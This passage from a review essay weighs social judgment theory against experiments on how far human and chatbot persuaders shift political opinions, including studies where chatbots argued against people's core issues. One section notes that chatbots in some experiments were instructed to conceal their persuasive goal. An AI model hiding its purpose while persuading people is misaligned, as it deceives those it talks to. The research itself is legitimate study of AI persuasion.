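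But Johnson and Eagly conceded that they could not separate the effect of the kind of involvement from the effect of knowledge. Participants knew a considerable amount about the issue in nine of the 15 studies of values and in none of the 20 studies of outcomes. A later doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, addressed this problem with two experiments. A personal stake made students more responsive to the quality of the arguments, but only if they knew little about the topic. The first experiment relied on students' own reports of their knowledge, and the second varied how much they knew, with the same result.

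This finding supports Johnson and Eagly's suspicion that a personal stake makes people open to strong arguments mainly while they are still forming an opinion. It also supports Petty and Cacioppo's view that knowledge changes how involved people respond. To predict persuasion, it therefore helps to measure both people's stake in an issue and what they already know and think about it. A patient who has just received a diagnosis and one who has argued about the treatment for years may have the same stake in it, but only the first is likely to be unusually open to a good argument.

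Another weakness in the evidence on values is that 12 of the 15 studies measured change from people's own earlier answers, and only two compared the more and less involved groups each with its own control group. If less involved people give less stable answers, their opinions may appear to change more even when the message has no greater effect on them. Tittler's figures show no such difference in stability, but they cover only four topics. The reported effect of −0.48 is good evidence that involved people resist persuasion, but weaker evidence of how strongly they resist it.

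A gap of half a standard deviation also doesn't show whether involved people changed their opinions at all. They could have moved toward the message less than others did, or not moved, or some of them could have moved away from it.

### The search for backfire

Reports of people moving away from a message are older than social judgment theory. Sherif cited reviews from 1937 onwards that described persuasion, no change, and change in the opposite direction. Sherif and colleagues gave the example of someone who expects peaceful use of atomic power within five years. That person might raise the estimate to six or seven after hearing that experts expect at least ten. In other conditions, the person rejects the experts' figure and becomes more entrenched.

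Two later studies made backfire prominent in research on politics. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Both sides said they became more convinced of their original view. But the researchers asked people to judge their own change, and someone who feels more convinced would not necessarily give a more extreme answer on an attitude scale. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim.

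Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the same reaction on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no reliable case of backfire. People generally moved towards the facts, even when these were awkward for their side. This is strong evidence that corrections rarely backfire, but less direct evidence about opinions, because someone can accept a corrected crime figure and still hold the same view on gun control.

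Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) also tested opinions in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They randomly assigned people to read information on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. According to Druckman's summary in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (2022), the information persuaded people on all three issues, regardless of how important the issue was to them or how extreme their view was. This challenges both the prediction that involved people shift less and the prediction that persuasion backfires.

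### Do different groups move by the same amount?

Coppock extended the argument in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). He found that people in different groups usually respond to political information in the same direction and by about the same amount. According to Druckman, this holds across party, age, education, race and gender.

Parallel movement is hard to reconcile with the threshold rule. Suppose Democrats average 70 and Republicans 30 on a scale of support for stricter gun laws, and both read an argument for a position of 90. If the Republicans are highly involved, and so have narrow latitudes, they should stay where they are or move away from the message. If both groups instead move up by 4 points, the threshold rule fails. So does the simplest version of the rival rule, under which Republicans should move three times as far as Democrats because they start three times as far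 from the message. However, evidence often has no clear position on the scale, so a researcher may not know the real distances.

Involvement could weaken persuasion even if both parties move by similar amounts. Suppose half of each party is highly involved and moves by 2 points, while the other half moves by 6. Both parties then move by 4 points on average, although involvement cuts the effect by two-thirds. Guess and Coppock's comparison by importance therefore tests the theory more directly than the comparison of Democrats with Republicans.

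Even that comparison needs a large sample. If an experiment's participants are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has about twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Suppose a message moves less involved people by 5 points and more involved people by 3. The average effect is 4 points, but the difference between the groups is 2. Detecting that difference as reliably as the average effect takes about 16 times as many people. A study can therefore be large enough to show convincingly that involved people move toward the message's position, but too small to show whether they move slightly less than others.

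Other research finds resistance. Druckman cites his earlier experiment with Kjersten Nelson, in which people with stronger attitudes on campaign finance reform responded less to messages that framed reform as a matter of free speech or of special interests. He also describes work by Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2020) on five less prominent issues, including fracking and the gold standard. People were more likely to keep their initial decision than to change it, whatever arguments they evaluated. This does not contradict Guess and Coppock, because people can stay on the same side of an issue and still move several points along a scale.

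Resistance also has more than one possible cause. Druckman points out that when a message fails, researchers often infer that people were protecting a belief or a group identity, although the message may have been unconvincing. People who want to be accurate also have reason to change their opinions less if they are already fairly certain. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure or manipulate people's motives as well as their opinions.

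The main objection to the evidence for parallel movement is that the issues studied may not be the ones participants care about most. Gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty are prominent in national politics, but a participant may care much more about disability benefits or a local school. Asking participants to rate each issue's importance only partly solves this problem. If people give high ratings to any issue that sounds important, as Sherif's group suspected, the "high importance" group will include many who are not deeply involved, and their larger shifts will hide any resistance among those who are. Researchers have since used language models to argue with participants about issues the participants chose themselves.

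## How far do chatbots move political opinions, and do opponents move least?

In most chatbot experiments, researchers choose the issue, so few participants argue about something that matters deeply to them. But these experiments provide a baseline for how far a chatbot moves people on an ordinary political question, and they are large enough to compare people who start out opposed to a position with everyone else.

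The largest set of experiments comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political stances, such as support for a flat tax rate even if it meant higher taxes for people with lower incomes. Across three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times. They were paid volunteers from an online platform, not a representative sample, although weighting the results by age, sex and education hardly changed them.

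Each participant received a stance at random and answered three questions about it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for the stance, whether or not the participant agreed with it. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

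The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Among the commercial models in the third experiment, the effect ranged from 8.6 points for an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 11.8 for a newer one.

According to social judgment theory, knowing where the listener stands should help a persuader. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's starting score and written reasons, and sometimes details such as age and party. This added only about 0.4 points to the effect. But these chatbots still had to argue for the same stance as the others. They could choose different arguments for each person, but not a position closer to the person's own, which is what the theory would recommend.

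Conversations moved people more than written messages did. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues give these advantages as 41% and 52%, though 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. Conversation might work better because it moves people in small steps, as in the example of Ivo, or because it has space for many more arguments than a 200-word message. These comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

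### Did opponents move least?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with a stance moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with 9.4 for all participants. This contradicts the prediction that opponents would stay where they were or move away, since the stance should fall into their latitude of rejection more often. If half of the participants began as opponents, the other half must have moved by about 3.6 points on average.

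The gap between initial opponents and the average participant grew from 5.8 points to 10.2 when the chatbots were more persuasive. The researchers used a machine-learning model to predict which combinations of language model, instructions and training would work best, then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect was 15.9 points for all participants in those conversations and 26.1 for initial opponents. The figure for opponents is less certain because only some of the 500 people were opponents. Still, the gap should have shrunk if forceful arguments provoked opponents.

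The two rules for calculating opinion change predict movement in opposite directions here. Suppose the chatbot argues for complete agreement, a score of 100, and an opponent starts at 25. The distance of 75 points is beyond even Lena's rejection threshold of 70, so under the threshold rule the opponent would move 15 points away from the chatbot's position. Under the rival rule, the opponent would move a fifth of the distance, or 15 points, towards it. The close match with the observed 15.2 is a coincidence, because the fraction and the starting point are both invented, but the direction of the observed change clearly favours the rival rule.

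This is strong evidence against a simple contrast effect, in which people resist a message only because it is far from their own view. It also counts against backfire as the typical response of people who disagree. It is much weaker evidence about involvement.

Opponents have more room to move. On a scale where 100 is complete agreement, someone who starts at 25 can rise by 75 points, and someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10. If both move a fifth of the way to 100, the first moves 15 points and the second 2, although the argument worked equally well on both. Under both rules, people who already agree should therefore shift only a little.

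But the limits of the scale are probably not the whole explanation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but changed behaviour mainly among existing supporters. A check for ceiling effects did not explain this split. A supporter whose score barely changes may therefore still respond to the conversation by acting on a view they already held. Experiments that record only opinions will make supporters look less responsive than they are.

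An average can also hide people who moved away from the stance. If nine in ten opponents moved 18 points towards it and the rest moved 10 points away, the average would still be 15.2. Those who moved away could be the most involved, as the strong reading of the theory predicts.

The most important limitation is that people can oppose a stance without caring about it. A participant who scored 40 on the flat tax may never have thought about the subject, just as Tittler's students had never thought about the unknown comedian. The questions measured how much people agreed with a stance, but not which other positions they would accept or reject. For many opponents, the stance may have fallen in the latitude of non-commitment, where some versions of the theory predict a good deal of change.

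The experiments therefore can't show whether involved people have an earlier turning point either. Opinion change was larger among people further from the stance and showed no sign of falling, but comparing opponents with everyone else is too coarse to detect a turning point.

### Arguing only with opponents

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran an experiment in which every persuasive chatbot argued against the participant's existing opinion. The 6,157 participants first said whether they agreed with a $15 US federal minimum wage, or with letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They could not give a neutral answer. Some then talked to one of four models released in the second half of 2025, while a placebo group did not.

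Chen and colleagues sorted answers into two categories by whether people took a given side. The table shows the effects in percentage points, so 20 means that the conversation changed the category of about 20 more people in every hundred than the placebo did.

| Model | Opponents of the policy, after arguments for it | Supporters of the policy, after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
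| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

All four models persuaded a substantial number of people who had disagreed with them, but they were about twice as effective with opponents of a higher minimum wage and of immigrants' access to college as with supporters. Both groups heard arguments against their own view, so the difference isn't obviously due to one group having more room to change its opinion. If supporters were more involved, social judgment theory could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest other possibilities: the models may argue better for liberal positions, the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade, or the result may be specific to these two issues. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because participants' own views determined which side the chatbot took.

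Counting people who change sides also makes the theory harder to test. A mild opponent can change sides by moving one step on the answer scale, but a strong opponent who moves one step only becomes a mild opponent and counts as unpersuaded. The people counted as persuaded could therefore be mostly those who started near the middle, who may be the least involved.

Muzafer Sherif expected a message far outside a person's latitude of acceptance to irritate them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, looked for this reaction among 1,500 UK adults who talked to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra. They used 60 stances from the *Science* experiments, mostly ones on which people had been easy to persuade. Opponents reacted somewhat as Sherif described. Participants who supported a stance less beforehand reported more anger during the conversation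 and argued more against the chatbot in their heads. But anger was low, averaging below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100.

Support for the stances rose by an average of 12.6 points between the first and second ratings. Everyone in this experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so part of that rise might have happened without one. It is more informative to compare the rise with that of a group that first read the chatbot's instructions, including an order to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. Reading the instructions did not increase anger or silent counterarguments more among opponents than among supporters.

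People can therefore become harder to persuade when they learn that someone is trying to persuade them, even if they care no more about the issue than before. This also affects the baseline, because the instructions came word for word from the *Science* experiments, so opponents there also heard from a chatbot instructed to hide its purpose. In a real campaign, people who care about an issue might recognise an attempt at persuasion more quickly, and their resistance could then be mistaken for an effect of involvement.

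### Does a nearer target work better?

In all these experiments, the people furthest from the chatbot's position were also its strongest opponents. To separate distance from opposition, researchers have to change what the chatbot argues for. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) partly did this in two US trials, in which GPT-4o tried to move people to the middle of the scale instead of the other side.

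In the first trial, 811 participants chose a position on American support for Ukraine, from 1 (end all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who started at the middle option, 4, which was to keep support at its current level. Participants then had up to six minutes with a chatbot. In one group it argued for the middle option, and in the other it encouraged people to feel confident in the view they already held.

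On average, the first group ended up 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the second. The scale has six steps from end to end, so this equals about 6.5 points out of 100. Most people in both groups gave the same answer before and after, so the difference came from a minority, most of whom moved one step.

Walter also compared people by their starting opinion. The more they supported Ukraine, the more likely they were to change, except that the most supportive people, at 7, changed less often than those at 6 even though they had further to go. This could be a turning point of the kind the theory predicts, but Walter did not test the pattern statistically, and each combination of the six starting opinions and two groups had on average fewer than 70 people. People at the two ends were about equally likely to move three steps to the middle, so extreme views did not rule out large changes.

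The second trial, with 838 participants, was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to another participant who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and some read a list of arguments. The chatbot moved people 0.14 steps towards the middle, the human persuaders 0.10 and the list 0.24. The human persuaders' effect could be due to chance, and so could the differences between the three groups.

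The changes in this trial are hard to interpret because every group was exposed to persuasion. If someone at 7, the end of the scale, gives slightly different answers from day to day, they can only move towards the middle. Nobody started in the middle, so no one could drift outwards from there to offset this. Some movement towards the middle would therefore appear even without persuasion.

In the *Science* experiments, conversation persuaded people more than a 200-word text did. In Walter's study, conversation had no clear advantage over a written list of every argument that Walter had supplied to the chatbot and the human persuaders. The number of arguments may therefore matter more than the back-and-forth, at least for a modest change of opinion.

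Opinions shifted by 6.5 points in the Ukraine trial and by 15.2 points among opponents in the UK, but the Ukraine participants had a nearer target and so less distance to cover. The smaller shift therefore doesn't show that a nearer target works worse. Walter's participants in the Ukraine trial started one to three steps from the middle, so their shift of 0.39 steps covered 13% to 39% of the distance. The UK opponents started 50 to 100 points from complete agreement, so their shift covered 15% to 30%, which is within the Ukraine range. The results are compatible with the rival rule, that people move the same fraction of the way to any target, but the trials differed in too many other respects to confirm it.

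Besides being nearer, the middle option was the existing policy, and Walter notes that it would have been the most common answer if the trial had not excluded the people who chose it. Participants may have moved there because it was familiar, popular or a reasonable compromise. A proper test would randomly assign people who all start at 7 to a chatbot that argues for 5, 4 or 1. No chatbot in Walter's trial argued for a distant position, so the trials show that chatbots can move people towards moderate views, but not that moderate targets work better than extreme ones.

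### Chatbots and human persuaders

The older evidence on involvement came from human persuaders, so it matters whether chatbots have similar effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. All of the studies compared a language model with human persuaders or human-written messages, so the pooled estimate is the difference between the two, not the effect of a chatbot compared with no persuasion.

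On average, language models and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this is half a point, with a plausible range from about 1 point in favour of humans to 2 in favour of the models.

The individual results varied widely, and chance doesn't explain about 76% of that variation. Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the topic nor the use of conversation explained it alone. Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but with only 12 results, this may come from fitting too many factors to too little data. The combined analysis also implied that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family once the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe. The studies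 also measured different outcomes, from agreement with a policy to readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues didn't test involvement or starting opinion as factors, so the meta-analysis can't show whether differences in how much people cared contributed to the variation.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have since outperformed human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader on ten UK policy stances. Elite competitive debaters chose the stances by voting for those they expected to argue best, and researched them in advance.

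| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI effect is larger than the 9.4 points found in the *Science* experiments. Better models may be one reason, but every chatbot in the newer study also used the style of argument that had worked best before, and the debaters had picked stances they thought were easy to defend.

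Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. This gap is a fair measure of AI's advantage with opponents. Some people would probably have changed their answer without any argument, as people in control groups do, but that applies equally to both kinds of persuader.

AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest among people who least supported the stance beforehand. At the 25th percentile of initial support, AI moved people 8.7 points further than humans did, compared with 3.7 points further at the 75th percentile. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed had less room to change. If the two percentiles were at scores of 30 and 70, for example, the groups would have 70 and 30 points of room, about the same ratio as 8.7 to 3.7. Even so, a chatbot might well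 have moved opponents who had resisted a human persuader, so a weak response to one persuader is poor evidence that the issue is part of someone's identity.

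## What happens when AI argues against the issue a person cares about most?

In five experiments reported in *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) asked American adults to write down a political issue they cared about deeply, their *core issue*, and their position on it. A language model then wrote arguments against that position.

The experiments ran between September 2022 and October 2023 and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are less capable than newer models. The models wrote single messages and never replied to participants. The results therefore concern how people react to reading an opposing argument, and a modern chatbot might do better in conversation.

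Velez and Liu designed the experiments to test motivated reasoning, the theory that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their existing commitments. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, Velez recalls that he trained in this theory but kept finding in his own research that people's beliefs followed the evidence. He imagined two of its leading proponents, Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, objecting that such experiments used unemotional arguments or issues nobody would bother to defend. Defenders of social judgment theory could raise the same objection to studies that looked for backfire and didn't find it. Both theories predict backfire mainly among people who care about the issue, though motivated reasoning attributes it to the wish to protect a view, and social judgment theory to the distance between the message and the person's own position.

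### Were the issues important to people?

Participants named issues on 66 topics. Abortion, health care, gun control, immigration, and climate change and pollution together made up just under half of the answers. No topic accounted for more than a quarter, so an experiment on any one topic would have missed what most of these people cared about.

In the second experiment, participants also chose a *peripheral issue*, one they followed but had no strong opinion on, from a list of ten. Velez and Liu compared this issue with the one each participant cared about most.

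| | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with own position (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Average certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Held the view for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Formed the view during the survey | 2% | 16% |
| Never discussed the issue in the past six months | 37% | 76% |
| Gave the same agreement rating in both waves | 81% | 44% |

Participants gave the second rating at least a week after the first and read arguments about the issue in between, so the last row reflects resistance to those arguments as well as stability over time. It also partly reflects the scale, because people who start at the top can only stay there or move down. But among those who started at the top, 87% stayed there on the core issue and 62% on the peripheral one.

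Velez and Liu call the agreement rating "attitude strength", but "agreement" is clearer here because "attitude strength" also covers certainty and importance. None of the measures covers whether people see the issue as part of who they are. Over a third of participants had not talked about their core issue for half a year, which doesn't fit well with Sherif's idea that groups sustain involvement. Still, these issues are much closer to what the theory is about than a topic chosen by a researcher, such as a flat tax.

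### Short arguments

In the first experiment, 1,782 participants read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about each one. Some were told to judge only whether the statements were true. Others were told to consider whether the statements fitted their existing beliefs, which should have encouraged them to defend their views.

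Opposing arguments made almost no difference to people's agreement or certainty. Agreement differed by less than 0.03 points between people who read them and people who read only supporting arguments. Certainty changed detectably in only one of four comparisons, falling by 0.88 points out of 100.

This is weak evidence against backfire, because 71% of participants had already rated their certainty at 100 and could not go higher. The arguments were also mild. One participant wanted Congress to address the cost of health care, and GPT-3's counterargument was that some solutions could be unpopular with voters and that addressing the problem could itself be costly. Someone could accept both points and still want Congress to act. The arguments were not unusually poor, though, since 200 people who compared GPT-3's opposing arguments on 21 topics with arguments from a debating website preferred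 GPT-3's half the time.

The second experiment used similar arguments, but the 1,313 people who completed it read arguments about both their core issue and their peripheral issue. It is the only one of the five that compares more and less involving issues. The table shows how much less certain people were, on a scale from 1 to 9, after reading opposing or mixed arguments than after reading only supporting ones.

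| Instructions | Arguments | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the truth | Opposing | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| Judge the truth | Mixed | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Consider own beliefs | Opposing | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Consider own beliefs | Mixed | −0.05 | −0.10 |

When people were instructed to judge the truth, the arguments reduced their certainty two to three times as much on the peripheral issue as on the core issue. Mixed arguments also lowered their agreement by 0.38 points on the peripheral issue but did not measurably change it on the core issue. This fits the prediction that people shift less on issues they are more involved in. Under the other instructions, no shift in certainty was clearly different from zero on either issue.

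The size of the gap also depends on how the shifts are standardized. People's certainty varied much less on core issues than on peripheral ones, with standard deviations of 0.88 and 1.96. Measured against each issue's own spread, the shifts in the first two rows are about 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations on core issues, and 0.27 and 0.20 on peripheral ones. Velez and Liu put the core shift at only 0.09, but that figure seems to use the wider spread. Some participants also formed their peripheral view during the survey, so, as with Tittler's unknown comedian, they may have moved more because they knew little, not because they cared little.

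Involvement had a clearer effect on how people judged the arguments. On their core issue, they rated supporting arguments 2.69 points stronger than opposing ones on a seven-point scale. On the peripheral issue, the gap was about half a point. Opposing arguments also increased the share of dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on core issues and 5 on peripheral ones. Social judgment theory predicts this harsher judgment, but also that it determines whether people change their views. Here, people dismissed more of what they read about their core issue, yet some still became slightly less certain.

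### A civil paragraph and a hostile one

For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had GPT-3.5 write a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" of each participant's position. A control group read an unrelated news-style text. One participant who wanted universal health care read that health care should indeed be a priority, but that a universal system would be expensive and inefficient and would limit people's choices.

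Agreement was 0.51 points (0.26 standard deviations) lower after the rebuttal than in the control group. This equals 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for whole conversations about ordinary political issues. Agreement fell most among the people who knew the most about politics. People who saw the rebuttal were still about as certain of their position, on a 1-to-9 scale, as the control group.

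The 0.51 may be too high for people who care deeply about an issue. Participants came from an online panel known for inattentive respondents, and only 68% of the control group fully agreed with their own stated position, compared with 85% to 89% of participants in the other experiments. Answers also varied much more than in the second experiment. Some people apparently disagreed with a view they had just expressed, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had summarised it badly or because they were not reading carefully. Careless readers might have rated the rebuttal instead of their own position, which would look like a large change of mind. However, Velez and Liu found similar effects among more and less attentive participants.

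Velez and Liu next developed two scales on which fewer people would start at the top. One measures how willing people are to defend their position, for example in a live interview or a campus speech. The other measures how willing they are to make sacrifices for it, such as losing a friend or going to jail. Velez and Liu call this scale "attitude extremity", although it doesn't measure how far a position lies from the middle.

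In the fourth experiment, which had 2,017 participants, GPT-3.5 was told to be "emotionally charged" and to attack what the person had said. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was absolutely absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. In the fifth experiment, 1,922 people each read a hostile argument, a civil one or an unrelated text. The table shows the effects compared with the unrelated text, on scales from 1 to 7.

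| Experiment | Argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs ("extremity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hostile | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| 5 | Hostile | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| 5 | Civil | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Hostile arguments made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position in both experiments, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but made them more willing to defend it only in the fourth experiment. Civil arguments made people less willing to defend their position. This is the best evidence in the series that civil arguments do not backfire on core issues, because about 87% of the control group scored below the top of the scale and could have risen. Willingness to make sacrifices was slightly higher after civil arguments, which is less reassuring, though the difference could be due to chance.

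The direct comparison between hostile and civil arguments only partly supports Velez and Liu's conclusion that hostile arguments were "uniquely polarizing". On willingness to bear costs, the hostile argument's effect was 0.11 points larger than the civil one's. If the three groups were of similar size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the two kinds of argument may not have differed on this measure. On willingness to defend the position, the difference was 0.20, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.38. The clearest effect of hostility in the fifth experiment was therefore to cancel the softening that a civil argument produced.

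Whether this counts as backfire is also debatable. Someone who becomes more willing to go to jail for free universities may still want the same policy as before. Their answer might also reflect only brief anger at an insult. But most participants already agreed completely with their own position, so greater commitment may be the only form backfire could take.

Velez concludes in *The Fairest Test* that people may follow evidence in ordinary conditions but resist when arguments "viciously attack what they care about". The attack clearly matters, but the experiments can't show whether caring about the issue also matters, because neither included an issue that participants cared little about. A hostile message might harden people's views just as much on an issue they had barely thought about.

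### Opposing people's most extreme views in conversation

Chatbots can also reply to what people say. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. They then sent at least six messages to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, about the issue on which their view was most extreme.

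All the political chatbots argued against the participant's view, but in different styles. An *unreceptive* chatbot was firm and direct. A *receptive* one hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided flatly contradicting them. A third did the same and also practised active listening, mainly by asking questions. A control group chatted about their experience with firefighters.

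Hruschka and Appel measured how far people's views were from the middle of the scale before and after the conversation. Across both experiments, the listening chatbot made views less extreme by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the control conversation, and the unreceptive chatbot by 0.28. Both are about 0.3 steps on the 11-point scale, or 3 points out of 100. The receptive chatbot without active listening was used only in the first experiment, where the differences in extremity between the four groups could all be due to chance.

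The control group matters because its members, who talked about firefighters, must also have moved towards the middle. Averaged over everyone, including the control group, views became less extreme by 0.55 steps in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second, which is more than an effect of 0.3 steps can explain. Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme answer, and such answers tend to be a little less extreme the next time.

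The chatbot's style influenced how people felt about their opponents much more than it influenced their views on the issue. Participants' self-rated warmth towards someone who would disagree with them on the issue improved by 0.55 standard deviations more after talking to the listening chatbot than after talking to the unreceptive one. The unreceptive chatbot even seems to have left people colder towards opponents than the firefighter conversation did, yet it softened their views as much as the listening chatbot. People who had talked to the listening chatbot also said they were more open to new information. More open people tended to moderate their views more, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.18), which may be why the two chatbots had similar overall effects on opinion.

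This result is a problem for social judgment theory. Participants started about four steps from the middle, out of a possible five, and heard arguments against their view. If distant messages usually backfire, their views should have become more extreme. But Hruschka and Appel chose issues on which participants held extreme views and did not ask whether they cared about them, so the study provides less evidence about involvement than Velez and Liu's experiments do.

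Other recent studies of AI conversations have found mixed results. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose a personally important issue from a list and discuss it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Chatbots that disagreed neither weakened nor strengthened participants' positions, compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed. Sherif's group traced much of involvement to group membership, so we would most expect disagreement from the rival party to backfire, but it did not.

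It is hard to say why these participants did not soften when Hruschka and Appel's did. The conversations were shorter, and Kim and colleagues were mainly interested in how the parties see each other. People may also resist more on an issue they choose as important than on one where they only hold an extreme view. That would fit the theory, but the studies differ in too many ways to conclude it.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared two ways of debating one of four issues with an AI partner. People's opinions depolarised by 0.20 standard deviations more when the AI presented the opposing side than when they had to argue it themselves. Both groups dealt with opposing arguments, so the result doesn't show how much the AI moved people compared with no debate.

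### Does tone change how distant a message seems?

Social judgment theory defines the latitudes by position, not tone. An argument against free universities takes the same position whether the writer is polite or rude. The theory can therefore explain Velez and Liu's results only if it includes a way for tone to affect the distance between the argument and the reader's own position.

Contrast could make an insulting message seem further from the reader's own view than it is. Someone who reads that free university is an absurd idea, and that they should stop expecting handouts, may assume that the writer opposes all public help for students. The message could then fall in the reader's latitude of rejection. Nash, who proposed persuading people in a series of small steps, also assumed that perceived distance is what counts. He noted that the boomerang effect is most likely when people are highly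 involved and the source seems weak. An abusive stranger is probably not a credible source. In Bochner and Insko's experiment on sleep, persuasion began to fall at a smaller distance when the source was less credible, and rudeness might have the same effect.

The hostile and civil paragraphs may also have differed in more than tone. One participant wanted to move money from defence to fighting pollution. GPT-3.5's civil reply called pollution a pressing issue and recommended a balance between the two, while its hostile reply called the suggestion reckless and irresponsible and offered no such balance. If many civil replies made concessions like this, they really were closer to what participants believed.

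Alternatively, an insult may harden people's views by itself, whatever position it comes with. Velez and Liu suggest that people may meet aggression with aggression and courtesy with openness. This agrees with Allahverdyan and Galstyan, who associated backfire with emotion and insults more than with distance.

The evidence leans towards this second explanation. Even the civil rebuttals in the third and fifth experiments disagreed strongly with positions that people held with near-total certainty, so many of them probably fell in the latitude of rejection regardless of tone. If they did, the strong reading of the theory is wrong about them, because they still softened people's views or made people less willing to defend them. Hruschka and Appel's results also support this explanation. If the unreceptive chatbot's manner had made its position seem more distant, people should have changed their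 opinions less, but it only worsened their feelings towards opponents. However, that chatbot was blunt rather than abusive.

None of these researchers measured latitudes or asked people where they thought a message stood, so we don't know whether insults work through contrast or by themselves. An experiment could settle this. Participants would fill in an ordered-alternatives booklet on their core issue, read a polite or insulting message at a randomly chosen distance from their own position, and place the message on the same list. If tone works through contrast, people should place the insulting version further away, and tone should matter most near the edge of the latitude of rejection. If insults work by themselves, they should harden people's views even when the message argues for something they already accept. Repeating the experiment on a peripheral issue would show whether people have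 to care about an issue for an insult to have this effect.

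## Do effects shrink as attitudes grow stronger?

The theory's first prediction is easiest to test within a single experiment, where people with strong and weak attitudes talk to the same chatbot and answer the same questions. Velez and Liu made one such comparison, between core and peripheral issues. Other researchers have compared topics or people across a range of attitude strengths, but they measured strength in different ways, and the results depend on the measure.

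### Topics that provoke strong opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant by text for ten minutes. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and party. The researchers assigned sides at random, so people often had to argue against their own view. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

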